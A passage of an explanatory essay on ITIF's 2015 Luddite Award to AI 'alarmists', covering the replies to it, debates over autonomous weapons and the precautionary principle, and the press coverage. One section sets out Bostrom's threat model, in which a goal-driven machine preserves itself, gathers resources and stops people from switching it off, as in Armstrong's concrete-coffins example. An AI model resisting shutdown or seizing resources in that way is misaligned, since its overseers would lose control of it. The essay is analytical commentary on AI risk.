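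Bostrom had also gone further than Russell and Tegmark, proposing that society should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) found this principle hard to disagree with but noted that Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to slow or how. As Russell and Tegmark said, the two open letters of 2015 did not call for a slowdown in AI research, but the idea of slowing a dangerous technology was already in Bostrom's book, which had started much of the discussion. The idea became more prominent later, with FLI's pause letter of 2023 and Russell's remark, reported by Fortune (2026), that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone.

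### What Bostrom had argued

According to ITIF, Bostrom expected AI's goals to become incompatible with those of humans, so that superintelligent machines would "seek to enslave or exterminate us". Russell and Tegmark called this a misrepresentation and ITIF's talk of self-awareness a "red herring", but they didn't explain what Bostrom had said.

His argument combines two claims, which Brundage set out in his review. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals. A person as clever as Einstein could in principle want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. They include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. A very capable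 machine with a badly chosen goal would therefore tend to protect itself and gather resources to pursue it.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, suggested that such a machine, if told to keep everyone "safe and happy", might bury them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The coffins would protect people from accidents, and the heroin would make them happy. The machine would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since people would then climb out and be less safe. It could do all this without hating anyone or being conscious, as long as it was good at following instructions and people had forgotten to rule this outcome out.

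ITIF therefore came close to Bostrom's view that the goals are incompatible, and even to his view of how things might end, since people in coffins are not much better off than slaves. But it was wrong to make harming people the machines' purpose. In Bostrom's account, the harm is a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

ITIF also turned a conditional argument into a prediction. As Dafoe and Russell pointed out, Bostrom wrote that his case did not depend on a big breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict when it would come. He thought outcomes could range from extremely good to human extinction. ITIF did have some basis for describing his view as alarming, because he argued that catastrophe was likely if developers took no special care.

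The mistake about the cause matters because much of ITIF's reassurance depended on it. If the danger required a machine that became conscious and turned against its makers, it would be reassuring that a learning thermostat is nowhere near conscious and that nobody knows how to build a machine with its own intentions. These points are much weaker against a danger that comes from a machine's competence. Hawking had himself said that the real risk was competence, not malice, according to City AM's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award*. Months before ITIF published its nominees, Brundage had also complained about opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing the limitations of present AI. He thought these pieces missed the point that making more advanced systems safe could be hard enough to justify research now, even if those systems were decades away.

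Brundage's review contains better objections that ITIF could have used. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence means being good at many separate mental tasks, so it can't be improved in a single place, and one project couldn't plausibly race ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably makes it improve faster, an assumption that Bostrom's account of a rapid takeoff seemed to depend on. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that machines might hit a "wall" of growing complexity that also limits human intelligence. All three addressed what Bostrom had written. Their objections count mainly against a sudden takeover, though, and a machine that improved slowly could still do harm if its goal were badly specified.

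Rodney Brooks, who advised Atkinson on his 2016 report, raised a different objection. He thought a program clever enough to subvert human society could not fail to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answered that the machine might understand those problems but would have no reason to treat them as problems if its goal left them out. This seems right for a machine with a fixed goal that people wrote down in advance, but less clearly so for one that learns what people want over time.

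Russell wanted the field to build that second kind of machine. In his proposal, a robot's only objective is to realise human values, but it starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from how people behave. Such a robot would let people switch it off, because it would expect them to do so only when that served their values better. Russell also listed difficulties, including that humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes their values hard to infer from their behaviour. His proposal was for doing AI research differently, and little in it suggests that he wanted the research to stop.

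### Starting early

ITIF had written that it "should not be debatable" that fully autonomous machines are a long way off. Russell and Tegmark replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers' predictions ranged from "not very far off" to never. Their main argument was that the hardest questions about keeping AI beneficial may take decades to answer, so it is prudent to start now even if people will not need the answers for many decades.

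In his 2019 article, Russell compared this to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take. The right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take.

This argument does not quite defeat ITIF's position. If people knew that dangerous machines were a hundred years away and that making them safe would take forty, they could wait sixty years. Russell and Tegmark's case depends on uncertainty about at least one of those numbers, and in 2015 both were very uncertain. The asteroid example obscures this a little, because astronomers would know when the collision would happen and what would hit Earth. Still, tens of millions of dollars for research is cheap insurance if there is any real chance that the century estimate is wrong. ITIF's best response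 would have been that early work is wasted when nobody knows what the machines will look like, but it did not develop that point in the passages the press quoted.

Russell and Tegmark were not entirely fair to ITIF here. They said that ITIF claimed safety research was unnecessary, and that Atkinson appeared to want researchers to "hide potential risks to humanity" rather than lose any funding. ITIF had called worrying premature, which is close to calling safety research unnecessary. But according to ITIF's own account, Atkinson had agreed at the June panel, with Russell present, that safety work should be happening now. Atkinson objected to talk of doomsday, and a scientist can avoid such talk without hiding a risk, at least when the risk is smaller than extinction.

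They ended this part of the reply by using ITIF's worry about public opinion as an argument for answering the safety questions. Without those answers, they argued, a local failure could reduce confidence in AI and slow the research down. Their example was the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with automated trading making the fall worse. The example is not very good, because automated trading continued afterwards under somewhat tighter rules.

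Russell later found a better example in nuclear power. He wrote in his 2019 article that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed the industry. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity a year as it had in the years immediately before Chernobyl, though rising construction costs and other factors probably contributed too. ITIF could also cite this history, since it shows how much public fear can hold back a technology. But the accidents frightened people more than any physicist's warning had, which supports Russell's view that the danger to AI's reputation lay in accidents rather than warnings.

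In slides for an FLI conference, Russell (2017) listed "it might be bad for funding" among bad reasons for not mentioning risks. He responded to it by listing nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, tobacco and global warming. Presumably he meant that playing down a risk tends to end badly. Genetically modified food is an awkward case for him, because ITIF regarded opposition to it as a groundless scare and had nominated the opponents for the same award.

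### The dispute over autonomous weapons

ITIF separately nominated the campaign for a ban on "killer robots." According to Gizmodo, the nomination's targets included the July 2015 letter, a United Nations meeting that year on a possible ban or other restrictions, and a report in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School urged a moratorium. Atkinson opposed a ban, arguing that replacing soldiers with robots would make an army more capable and put far fewer of its people at risk. He also said it was "possible" that people could program the weapons to engage only known enemy combatants, which might mean fewer civilian deaths.

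The first reason is valid, but it applies to robots in general. A remotely piloted drone also keeps its operator away from the battlefield, and the July letter did not seek to ban such drones. Autonomy adds other advantages, such as faster reactions and the ability to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. A military might value these highly, but they are a separate argument from saving soldiers' lives.

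The two sides disagreed about whether machines would be able to follow the laws of war that protect civilians. These laws require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that fighters often try to conceal who they are, that recognising them takes a human understanding of other people's behaviour, and that "it is not credible to assume a solution will be found". The Heritage Foundation, another Washington think tank, maintained in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons can comply with these laws.

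The two camps had swapped their usual positions on AI. Atkinson, who thought present systems narrow, expected that machines might manage one of the hardest judgments a soldier makes. Human Rights Watch assumed they never would, and Russell elsewhere warned against this kind of assumption. A case for a ban is safer if it doesn't depend on the weapons working badly. The July letter's signatories had such a case. They feared an arms race that would turn autonomous weapons into "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a phrase City AM quoted. Weapons that are accurate, cheap and available to anyone could be worse than inaccurate ones. Atkinson's two reasons don't address this fear, and Gizmodo objected that the enemy would eventually develop its own version.

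Russell and Tegmark replied by citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons as a precedent. They said biologists and chemists had supported the bans, which neither stopped those sciences from flourishing nor harmed American national security. They cited President Richard Nixon on national security and credited him with proposing the Biological Weapons Convention. In fact, Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and backed a treaty that Britain had drafted.

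The earlier bans on chemical and biological weapons are a strong reply to ITIF's claim that a ban on autonomous weapons would work against useful innovation. A chemist can develop a new drug without nerve gas, and a researcher can improve computer vision without building a weapon. The bans are a weaker reply on security, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a large secret programme in violation of it, and the Syrian government used chemical weapons in the 2010s. Compliance would probably be even harder to check for autonomous weapons, because a software update may be enough to turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. A ban that some states secretly break can still be worth having, but Russell and Tegmark called the earlier bans "successful" without mentioning these problems.

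As of 2026, no international treaty bans autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked states to reach a binding agreement by that year. The main talks take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can delay a ban that most other governments want.

### Who answered

No direct reply from Atkinson to Russell and Tegmark has turned up. ITIF (2016) mentioned neither of them when it announced the winner on 19 January 2016. Their reply may have influenced Atkinson's softer words about Musk and Hawking that day, though several journalists had made similar points. He did not change his position on Bostrom. In June 2016, ITIF's report on AI myths still described the fear as one of "Skynet"-like machines that "decide the world is better off without us".

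Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and also thought the worry overblown, was more conciliatory when Dafoe and Russell criticised him that autumn. In an article disputing Bostrom's survey, he had quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response printed below their piece, Etzioni apologised for the quotation and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, though he still disagreed with them on many of the details.

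Russell returned to the charge of Luddism in 2019, in an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He called the accusation "completely misdirected" and compared it to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction. But he was answering Etzioni, who had likened the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and he did not mention ITIF or its award. No response to the award from Musk, Hawking, Gates or Bostrom has been found.

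## Critics who defended caution towards new technology

Several other critics of the award said little about superintelligence and objected instead to ITIF's general view that innovation is almost always good and that people who question it do harm. Most of their arguments would apply equally to a dispute about chemicals or crops.

### Responsible innovation

Andrew Maynard, who taught at Arizona State University's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, replied to ITIF a week after it published its nominees, in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (Maynard, 2015). He agreed that innovation drives growth and prosperity, but thought ITIF had missed "by a mile" the importance of innovating responsibly, which means asking early what a technology could do to people and changing course to avoid disasters.

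Maynard's example was a summit on human gene editing held that month by the American and Chinese academies of sciences and Britain's Royal Society. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to make inheritable changes to human genes in the clinic until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Maynard considered them responsible scientists rather than neo-Luddites. They had asked for more than the AI researchers did in their January letter, because they wanted colleagues to hold off on one use of the technology. The example also shows a weakness in Maynard's position, since society may never broadly agree about gene editing and he did not say who should decide when it had.

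Maynard thought Musk deserved applause for asking what could go wrong, but had not gone far enough. Musk had responded to his fears by helping to found OpenAI, which meant speeding up AI in the hope that wider participation would make it more responsible. Maynard thought this still assumed that the answer to technology innovation is "more technology innovation". He was right that OpenAI would speed up AI, since it became one of the leading developers. His criticism also implies that Musk's position was closer to ITIF's than either seemed to notice.

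The essayist Julie Wittes Schlack went further in *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, published by the Boston radio station WBUR in April 2016. She admitted to knowing almost nothing about AI and was alarmed instead by the belligerence of the debate. She argued that caution can produce innovation, giving the example of scientists whose doubts about nuclear power kept research on renewable energy going while utilities were building reactors. This is plausible, but the oil crises of the 1970s also gave governments a strong reason to fund such research. She assumed that nuclear power is neither safe nor cheap enough, although coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity.

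Zachary Loeb, then a graduate student at New York University, had criticised the first round of awards. He argued in *Warding Off General Ludd* that ITIF really opposed any attempt by governments or public-interest groups to regulate technology, and that insulting Luddites was safer than saying so. ITIF had begun its report by calling innovation the source of human progress, a claim Loeb thought it needed to prove. He asked who profits from an innovation and who lives beside the dump for discarded electronics. He saw innovation as one of several values that a society has to balance.

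Loeb's reading fits many of the 2014 nominees, such as the states that had cracked down on Uber and Airbnb, but it fits ITIF itself less well. He described ITIF's outlook as free-market ideology, yet ITIF has lobbied for large federal programmes. His reading also doesn't fit the AI "alarmists" of 2015 neatly, because ITIF criticised them mainly for frightening people, although Musk had said in 2014 that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI.

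### The Golden Fleece

The writer Lewis Perelman objected to the use of a mocking award. His *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published on Medium in February 2016 and later in ACM Ubiquity, compared it to the Golden Fleece Awards that Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire said he was exposing wasteful public spending, but he often chose government-funded research that sounded silly. Perelman cited Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, who thought the awards had made people afraid of public humiliation and so less willing to take the risks that discovery requires. ITIF had copied a practice that many people said harmed innovation, which ITIF existed to promote.

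The comparison is good but not exact. Proxmire was a senator whose targets depended on public grants, whereas ITIF had no money to withhold and Musk and Hawking did not need any from it. Catmull was giving his own judgement of the chilling effect, which nobody seems to have measured. But the Golden Fleece shows that ridicule can threaten support for research, and ITIF had accused the "alarmists" of threatening that support through fear.

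Perelman also rejected the premise that all innovation is good. He had written earlier that if people value innovation regardless of its consequences, then terrorist and criminal networks are among the world's leading models of "best practices". He asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, were Luddites too. ITIF could answer that it called innovation "almost always" good, which allows for exceptions, but it would then have to explain how to recognise an exception in time.

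Unlike Loeb, Perelman shared some of ITIF's frustration. He thought that alarms about genetically modified organisms, electromagnetic fields and vaccines were unsubstantiated, contradicted by the evidence or bogus. He argued that the honest response is to point out the errors, not to smear every sceptic with the same label. He did not entirely follow this advice, since he called the awards "dumb" and said he knew of no substantive contribution Atkinson had made to science.

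### Warnings that people ignored

Maynard's main evidence was *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a pair of reports from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. In the first, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) presented 14 case studies of hazards, including asbestos, radiation, overfishing and mad cow disease. They asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what people could learn from it. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the authors were to judge decisions in the spirit of the times and not with hindsight.

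Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and in 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, found that officials ignored such reports rather than refuting them. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The first large British study, in 1930, found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more.

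Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but by 1968 had prosecuted only two employers under them. Meanwhile, researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer that appears on average about 40 years after first exposure and usually kills within a year. Gee and Greenberg estimated 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment, are a similar case. Animal tests in 1937 pointed to harm, and Gee (2014) noted that workers showed signs of liver damage in the same decade, but governments and industry did not act until the 1970s. The delay mattered more than it would have for most products because, as the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explained, PCBs last for many years and spread everywhere, so a ban cannot quickly remove them.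 People knew enough about this persistence and spread at the outset to treat them as a warning sign.

These cases count against Atkinson's innovation principle, under which governments deal with risks "if and when they arise". An asbestos worker could feel well for decades after inhaling a fatal dose, so by the time harm was visible, a great deal more was unavoidable. But asbestos gives only limited support to caution before proof, because the risk had clearly arisen by 1930, and a government that took Atkinson's principle seriously would have enforced the rules of 1931. For most of that period, Britain failed by ignoring sick workers, which neither principle recommends.

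The warnings about the ozone layer are a closer parallel to those about AI. In 1974 chemists explained how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, though they could not point to anyone who had been harmed. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. So governments have sometimes been right to act on a theoretical warning. However, the chemists could test parts of their theory in a laboratory and measure the gases in the air, and nobody could run comparable tests on a superintelligent machine in 2015.

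### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

All 14 cases in the 2001 report were warnings that had turned out to be justified. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none they thought suitable. The second report, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), began with a chapter on this gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They checked each one against scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

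They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. The cases divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, PCBs, asbestos in schools |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
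| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases makes them look rarer than the evidence supports, because 32 of the cases were undecided. Of another 32 that the researchers classified simply as real or false, four were false, or one in eight. Even if a risk was real, it does not follow that regulating it was worth the cost, a question they called highly subjective.

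Their definition also leaves out the kind of harm that ITIF feared most from the "alarmists". In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. The chapter lists this as an "unregulated alarm" because no government restricted the vaccine, but it is a clear example of a mistaken warning that turned people away from a useful technology. The other ten unregulated alarms were not all mistaken. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

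Critics of precaution blame public fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 for the end of new orders for nuclear plants in the United States. Hansen and Tickner replied that the industry's decline had started earlier. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. This evidence weakens the claim that fear caused the decline, but it cannot show how many plants fear prevented later.

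### Genetically modified food and the choice of cases

ITIF's strongest counter-example was probably genetically modified food, a subject on both of its lists of nominees. By 2015 people had been eating such food for about twenty years, and in 2016 a large review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that it was riskier to human health than conventional food. Opposition to it may also have done serious harm. Around 2000, scientists created golden rice, which supplies vitamin A, but two decades later hardly any farmers grew it, though technical problems caused part of the delay.

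Hansen and Tickner nevertheless put genetically modified organisms among the undecided cases. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, called this a "knee-jerk reaction" in an article on the Cambridge Network's website. The group wrongly said that the MMR vaccine was in the same category, but its complaint about modified crops has some merit, at least on food safety. Reclassifying them would raise the number of false alarms only from four to five. However, counting cases gives each one equal weight, and a mistake about a technology that could change farming worldwide may do more harm than dozens of mistakes about sweeteners or hair dye. Likewise, asbestos may have done more harm than many useful products did good.

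ITIF and the European Environment Agency had each chosen cases that supported their own view. The agency's editors picked hazards where the warnings had proved right, and several authors, including two who worked for Greenpeace, had long been involved in the disputes they described. ITIF picked opponents of technologies that it already considered beneficial. A government cannot learn from either list how often warnings are correct. Fourteen justified warnings could come from a total of twenty or two thousand, and ten foolish objections are equally poor evidence about objections in general.

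The review of 88 cases doesn't solve this problem, because most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation and other writers on false alarms. The review is good evidence that such critics often chose poor examples. To estimate how often precaution is a mistake, researchers would need to list all the warnings from some past period before knowing how they turned out, and then find out what happened in each case.

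### Weighing the two principles

Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defended ITIF's principle by arguing that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. That claim may well be true, but it doesn't settle what to do about any particular innovation. If 99 new materials are harmless and the hundredth is asbestos, presuming safety is right 99 times and could still do more harm than good.

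Whether to restrict a technology early depends on the probability *p* that it is seriously harmful, the net harm *H* that the restriction would prevent if it is, and the benefit *B* that the restriction would forfeit if it is not. Restriction has the better expected result when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). The probability must exceed 50 percent if the harm and the benefit are equal, but only 10 percent if the harm is nine times as large.

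Both principles are shortcuts for cases where nobody knows these numbers. Atkinson's assumes that *p* is usually low, and the precautionary principle allows for a very large *H*. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) argues that the weak forms of the two are compatible because both require decision-makers to weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. The agency's editors accepted this in 2001, when they wrote that too much precaution can lead to significant losses in innovation and science.

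The calculation also favours measures that lose little if the alarm is false. Most of the agency's twelve lessons are of this kind, such as monitoring for early signs of harm, looking for gaps in knowledge and comparing alternatives. So is the safety research that Atkinson supported. The two principles conflict much more over bans and delays, which can mean losing large benefits.

The American swine flu programme of 1976, one of the four false alarms, shows how hard it can be to find a middle course. After an outbreak at an army base, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until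 the danger was clearer. That would have spared the people the vaccine harmed, but officials feared they could not distribute the doses in time if the flu returned.

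## How the press covered the award

More than a dozen outlets covered the nominations after ITIF published them on 21 December 2015. Fewer covered the result, which ITIF announced on 19 January 2016, though at least nine did. The best-known outlets were the Guardian, the Independent and CNET, and most of the rest were technology sites and trade publications. Some reporters relayed what ITIF had said and others ridiculed it, but nearly all worked from ITIF's texts and old remarks by Musk and Hawking.

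### The nominations

Among the straight news reports, International Business Times UK led with Gates, Musk and Hawking, quoted ITIF at length and gave Hawking's BBC interview as background. Silicon UK led with ITIF's phrase "innovation killers" and was unusual in describing ITIF, which it said opposed policies limiting what companies may do. It also explained that the Luddites were mostly independent craftsmen who expected the new machines to concentrate economic power in the hands of mill owners. They sound more reasonable in this account than in ITIF's, where Ned Ludd simply wanted to halt industrial progress.

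On the evening of 21 December, SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket upright for the first time. Price opened her Guardian report with the landing. In *Elon Musk Nominated for Luddite Award Over “Alarmist” Views on AI*, for the hardware site eTeknix, Allen called it the high point of Musk's year before turning to his "less distinguished honour". Russell and Tegmark mentioned it in their reply. Schlack's essay, published by WBUR the following April, began with another SpaceX landing, on a platform at sea. The contrast between the landings and the award made a good opening but didn't answer Atkinson's complaint.

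Eight of the December reports also brought up OpenAI, which had launched ten days before the nominations and which ITIF had not mentioned. VentureBeat said that OpenAI made the nomination "even sillier". A columnist for Fortune (2015) was not impressed by the launch, and said that he was not frightened of intelligent machines because history suggests that people eventually harness technology. The business press had therefore carried ITIF's calm view of the danger a week before ITIF published its list.

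VentureBeat, in one of several pieces that attacked the award outright, blamed a "tech-libertarian mindset" in which anyone who hints at the slightest restriction on technology companies becomes an enemy of the future. This criticism, like Loeb's similar criticism of the first awards, fits the AI nomination poorly. On 29 December, Autoblog, a car site, listed Musk's work on electric cars, space travel, online banking, solar power and high-speed tube transport, and called the label "a little far-fetched, to say the least".

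Blum wrote in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, an article for the science and culture site Inverse, that no plausible definition of a Luddite could include Musk and that ITIF was "doing a fine job of trolling the science press". He had a point about the press. If ITIF wanted coverage, accusing someone who builds rockets of opposing technology was a good way to get it, and Blum's article added to that coverage.

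Gizmodo engaged most fully with ITIF's case. It found most of the list sensible and objected only to the two AI entries. It also answered the claim about funding directly, arguing that OpenAI and the billions being spent on AI elsewhere showed that Atkinson's worry was overstated. Most other reporters cited OpenAI only as evidence that Musk liked technology. George Dvorsky, a contributing editor at Gizmodo's sister site io9, had signed FLI's January letter, which gave Gizmodo a small stake in the dispute that it did not mention.

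Fudzilla's *Gates, Hawking, Musk are Luddites of 2016* (2015) was among the more frivolous articles. It followed the International Business Times UK story closely and added four nominees to ITIF's list, including people who fear that solar panels will drain the sun.

Two trade reports did not mention AI. Route Fifty covered the states on the list, and Eggerton's *ITIF Nominates FCC as Innovation Killer*, written for the broadcasting industry, covered the Federal Communications Commission's nomination for its net neutrality rules. Both explained ITIF's policy argument in some detail, and Route Fifty linked to the poll. These reports may have been more useful to ITIF than many of the articles about Musk, because they reached people who work on these policies and no celebrity distracted from the argument.

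### The result

The January reports relied mainly on one press release. IoT Now, a trade site, ran it almost word for word. The Independent covered the result the same day in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016). City AM and the British and American editions of International Business Times printed short reports. All four included Atkinson's praise of the two men as pioneers. City AM added its own remark that neither was exactly afraid of technology.

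A few journalists did more. CNET obtained Atkinson's comments about tone, which ITIF (2016) later reproduced. Tess Townsend wrote for the business magazine Inc. that the award seemed to exaggerate the sceptics' hysteria, according to a repost of her article, Buztrend's *Elon Musk Named World's Leading Luddite (Yes, You Read That Right)* (2016). She also questioned the claim that AI would create jobs, noting that researchers at the consulting firm McKinsey and the investor Vinod Khosla expected it to destroy a large share of jobs, at least at first. These competing forecasts don't refute Atkinson, but they showed readers that economic benefits he treated as obvious were disputed.

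At least one outlet seems to have asked AI researchers what they thought. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Elon Musk’s Luddite Award is making Seattle researchers say* is an excerpt from a report whose headline ends with "I told you so". The researchers had presumably been saying, as ITIF did, that the fears were overblown.

Inverse changed its tone between the two rounds. In *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, published in January, Patel still found the label ridiculous and thought it got in the way of a discussion worth having early. But he said this didn't let the winners "off the hook", because AI was nowhere near causing an apocalypse and an open letter predicting one would only feed public fears. This was close to Atkinson's position. Bolton and IoT Now reported the winning share of 27 percent, but neither mentioned that ITIF had not said how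 many people voted.

### What the reporters got wrong

ITIF gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries", and its January release named Musk and Hawking only in Atkinson's quotations. International Business Times UK wrote in its second round of reports that the two had "jointly won". City AM also gave them the award in its headline, but added "other AI sceptics" in the text. The American International Business Times was more careful and described them as members of the coalition. ITIF was partly responsible for the simplification, since it named no other members of the coalition in either press release and posted its extract from CNET under a heading that presented Musk and Hawking as the winners.

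The confusion between AI and autonomous weapons was more serious. ITIF had nominated the "alarmists" and the campaigners against killer robots separately, and only the "alarmists" won. Bolton wrote in the Independent that the winners had warned about both AI and autonomous weapons, and he treated the July letter on weapons as the main reason for the award. He also wrote that the letter warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, which it did not. He said that Musk and Hawking were not directly named as nominees, although ITIF had named both in December. The remark about OpenAI that he attributed to Atkinson does not appear in ITIF's January statement; Atkinson had spoken only of Musk's investment in AI research.

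Blum and Patel also traced the AI nomination to the July letter. Patel's article contradicts itself as a result. It presents that letter as the reason for the award, but its closing list of nominees who "actually seem more deserving of the prize" begins with the letter's own backers, the advocates of a ban on killer robots. Gizmodo traced the same nomination to the January letter on research, and Autoblog described a single letter that combined features of both. ITIF mentioned neither letter in its press releases, but it added to the confusion by listing the two nominations side by side, naming Hawking in both, and comparing the weapons campaign to "the fight over artificial intelligence".

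Someone who read only the Independent could reasonably have concluded that ITIF gave people a booby prize for opposing robot weapons. That reader would have thought the award harsher than it was and missed ITIF's argument about AI research.

Patel also listed Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, among the "grand prize winners", but ITIF did not name him in either press release. Wozniak had signed both open letters, and Patel probably inferred from this that he had won. Perelman similarly included Wozniak and the geneticist George Church among the scientists Atkinson had supposedly called Luddites. By that reasoning, Oren Etzioni would also have been a winner. The Future of Life Institute lists him among the prominent signatories of the January letter, although he thought fears of superintelligence were overblown.

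ITIF did not name Gates in its press releases, but Russell and Tegmark wrote that it called him out by name in its report, so the reporters who included him in December were probably right. Gizmodo was almost certainly wrong to say that he had signed FLI's letter. The published lists of notable signatories for the January and July letters both include Musk, Hawking and Wozniak but not Gates, and someone so well known would have been listed if he had signed.

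Some reports also got dates wrong. ITIF gave the award for stirring up fear in 2015, but the warnings that reporters quoted most often came from 2014. Musk's tweet that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes" dates from August of that year, his remark about the demon from October and Hawking's BBC interview from December. Even Atkinson's example in January 2016, "summoning the demon", was fifteen months old. International Business Times UK misdated the tweet to 2015, as Silicon UK did Musk's appearance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Fudzilla the BBC interview. Fudzilla's source had given the correct year, so Fudzilla introduced the error when rewriting the story.

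The dates matter because some of what the winners said in 2015 was milder. In an October answer on Reddit, Hawking urged people to start safety research now "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Innovation Group Nominates Elon Musk for ‘2015 Luddite of The Year Award’* quoted that answer but made worse mistakes elsewhere. It said that ITIF had called Musk an alarmist for pledging $1 billion to stop the spread of autonomous robots. ITIF had made no such complaint, and the claim confuses OpenAI with the weapons campaign.

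It also reported that the National Rifle Association and the French government had won the previous year's award, though ITIF had only nominated them. The award had actually gone to four states for blocking Tesla. Journalists looking for irony would have found that more relevant than the rocket, but hardly anyone except the Kurzweil Library reported it.

### How far the coverage served ITIF

The coverage partly succeeded as publicity for ITIF's views. Many thousands of people presumably read Atkinson's own words. The Guardian, International Business Times UK and Silicon UK all repeated his claim that doomsday talk makes AI research harder to fund, and none asked for an example. ITIF had little direct evidence for that claim, so uncritical repetition served it better than close examination would have.

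But most of the same articles also repeated the warnings, quoting Musk's "biggest existential threat" or Hawking's prediction about the end of the human race, often beside Atkinson's objection to such talk. International Business Times UK illustrated its December story with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Gizmodo used pictures from *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *RoboCop*. ITIF maintained that such stories frighten the public, but its award led to more of them. The articles don't show whether they frightened anyone.

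In an essay for the website Edge, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained about an endless supply of AI "news stories, as distinct from news itself". Many of them, he said, reported the opinions of eminent people who did not work in the field. News of the award was similar, since it reported a think tank's opinion of famous people's views rather than a discovery or decision.

In his ACM Ubiquity article of February 2016, Perelman wrote that the awards had "garnered little attention". This seems a little harsh, since ITIF was a small organisation running a web poll and two national British newspapers covered it. FLI's January letter had received more coverage. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed thirteen outlets as a sample, including the BBC, CNBC and the Telegraph. In both cases, the number of articles is a poor measure of readership.

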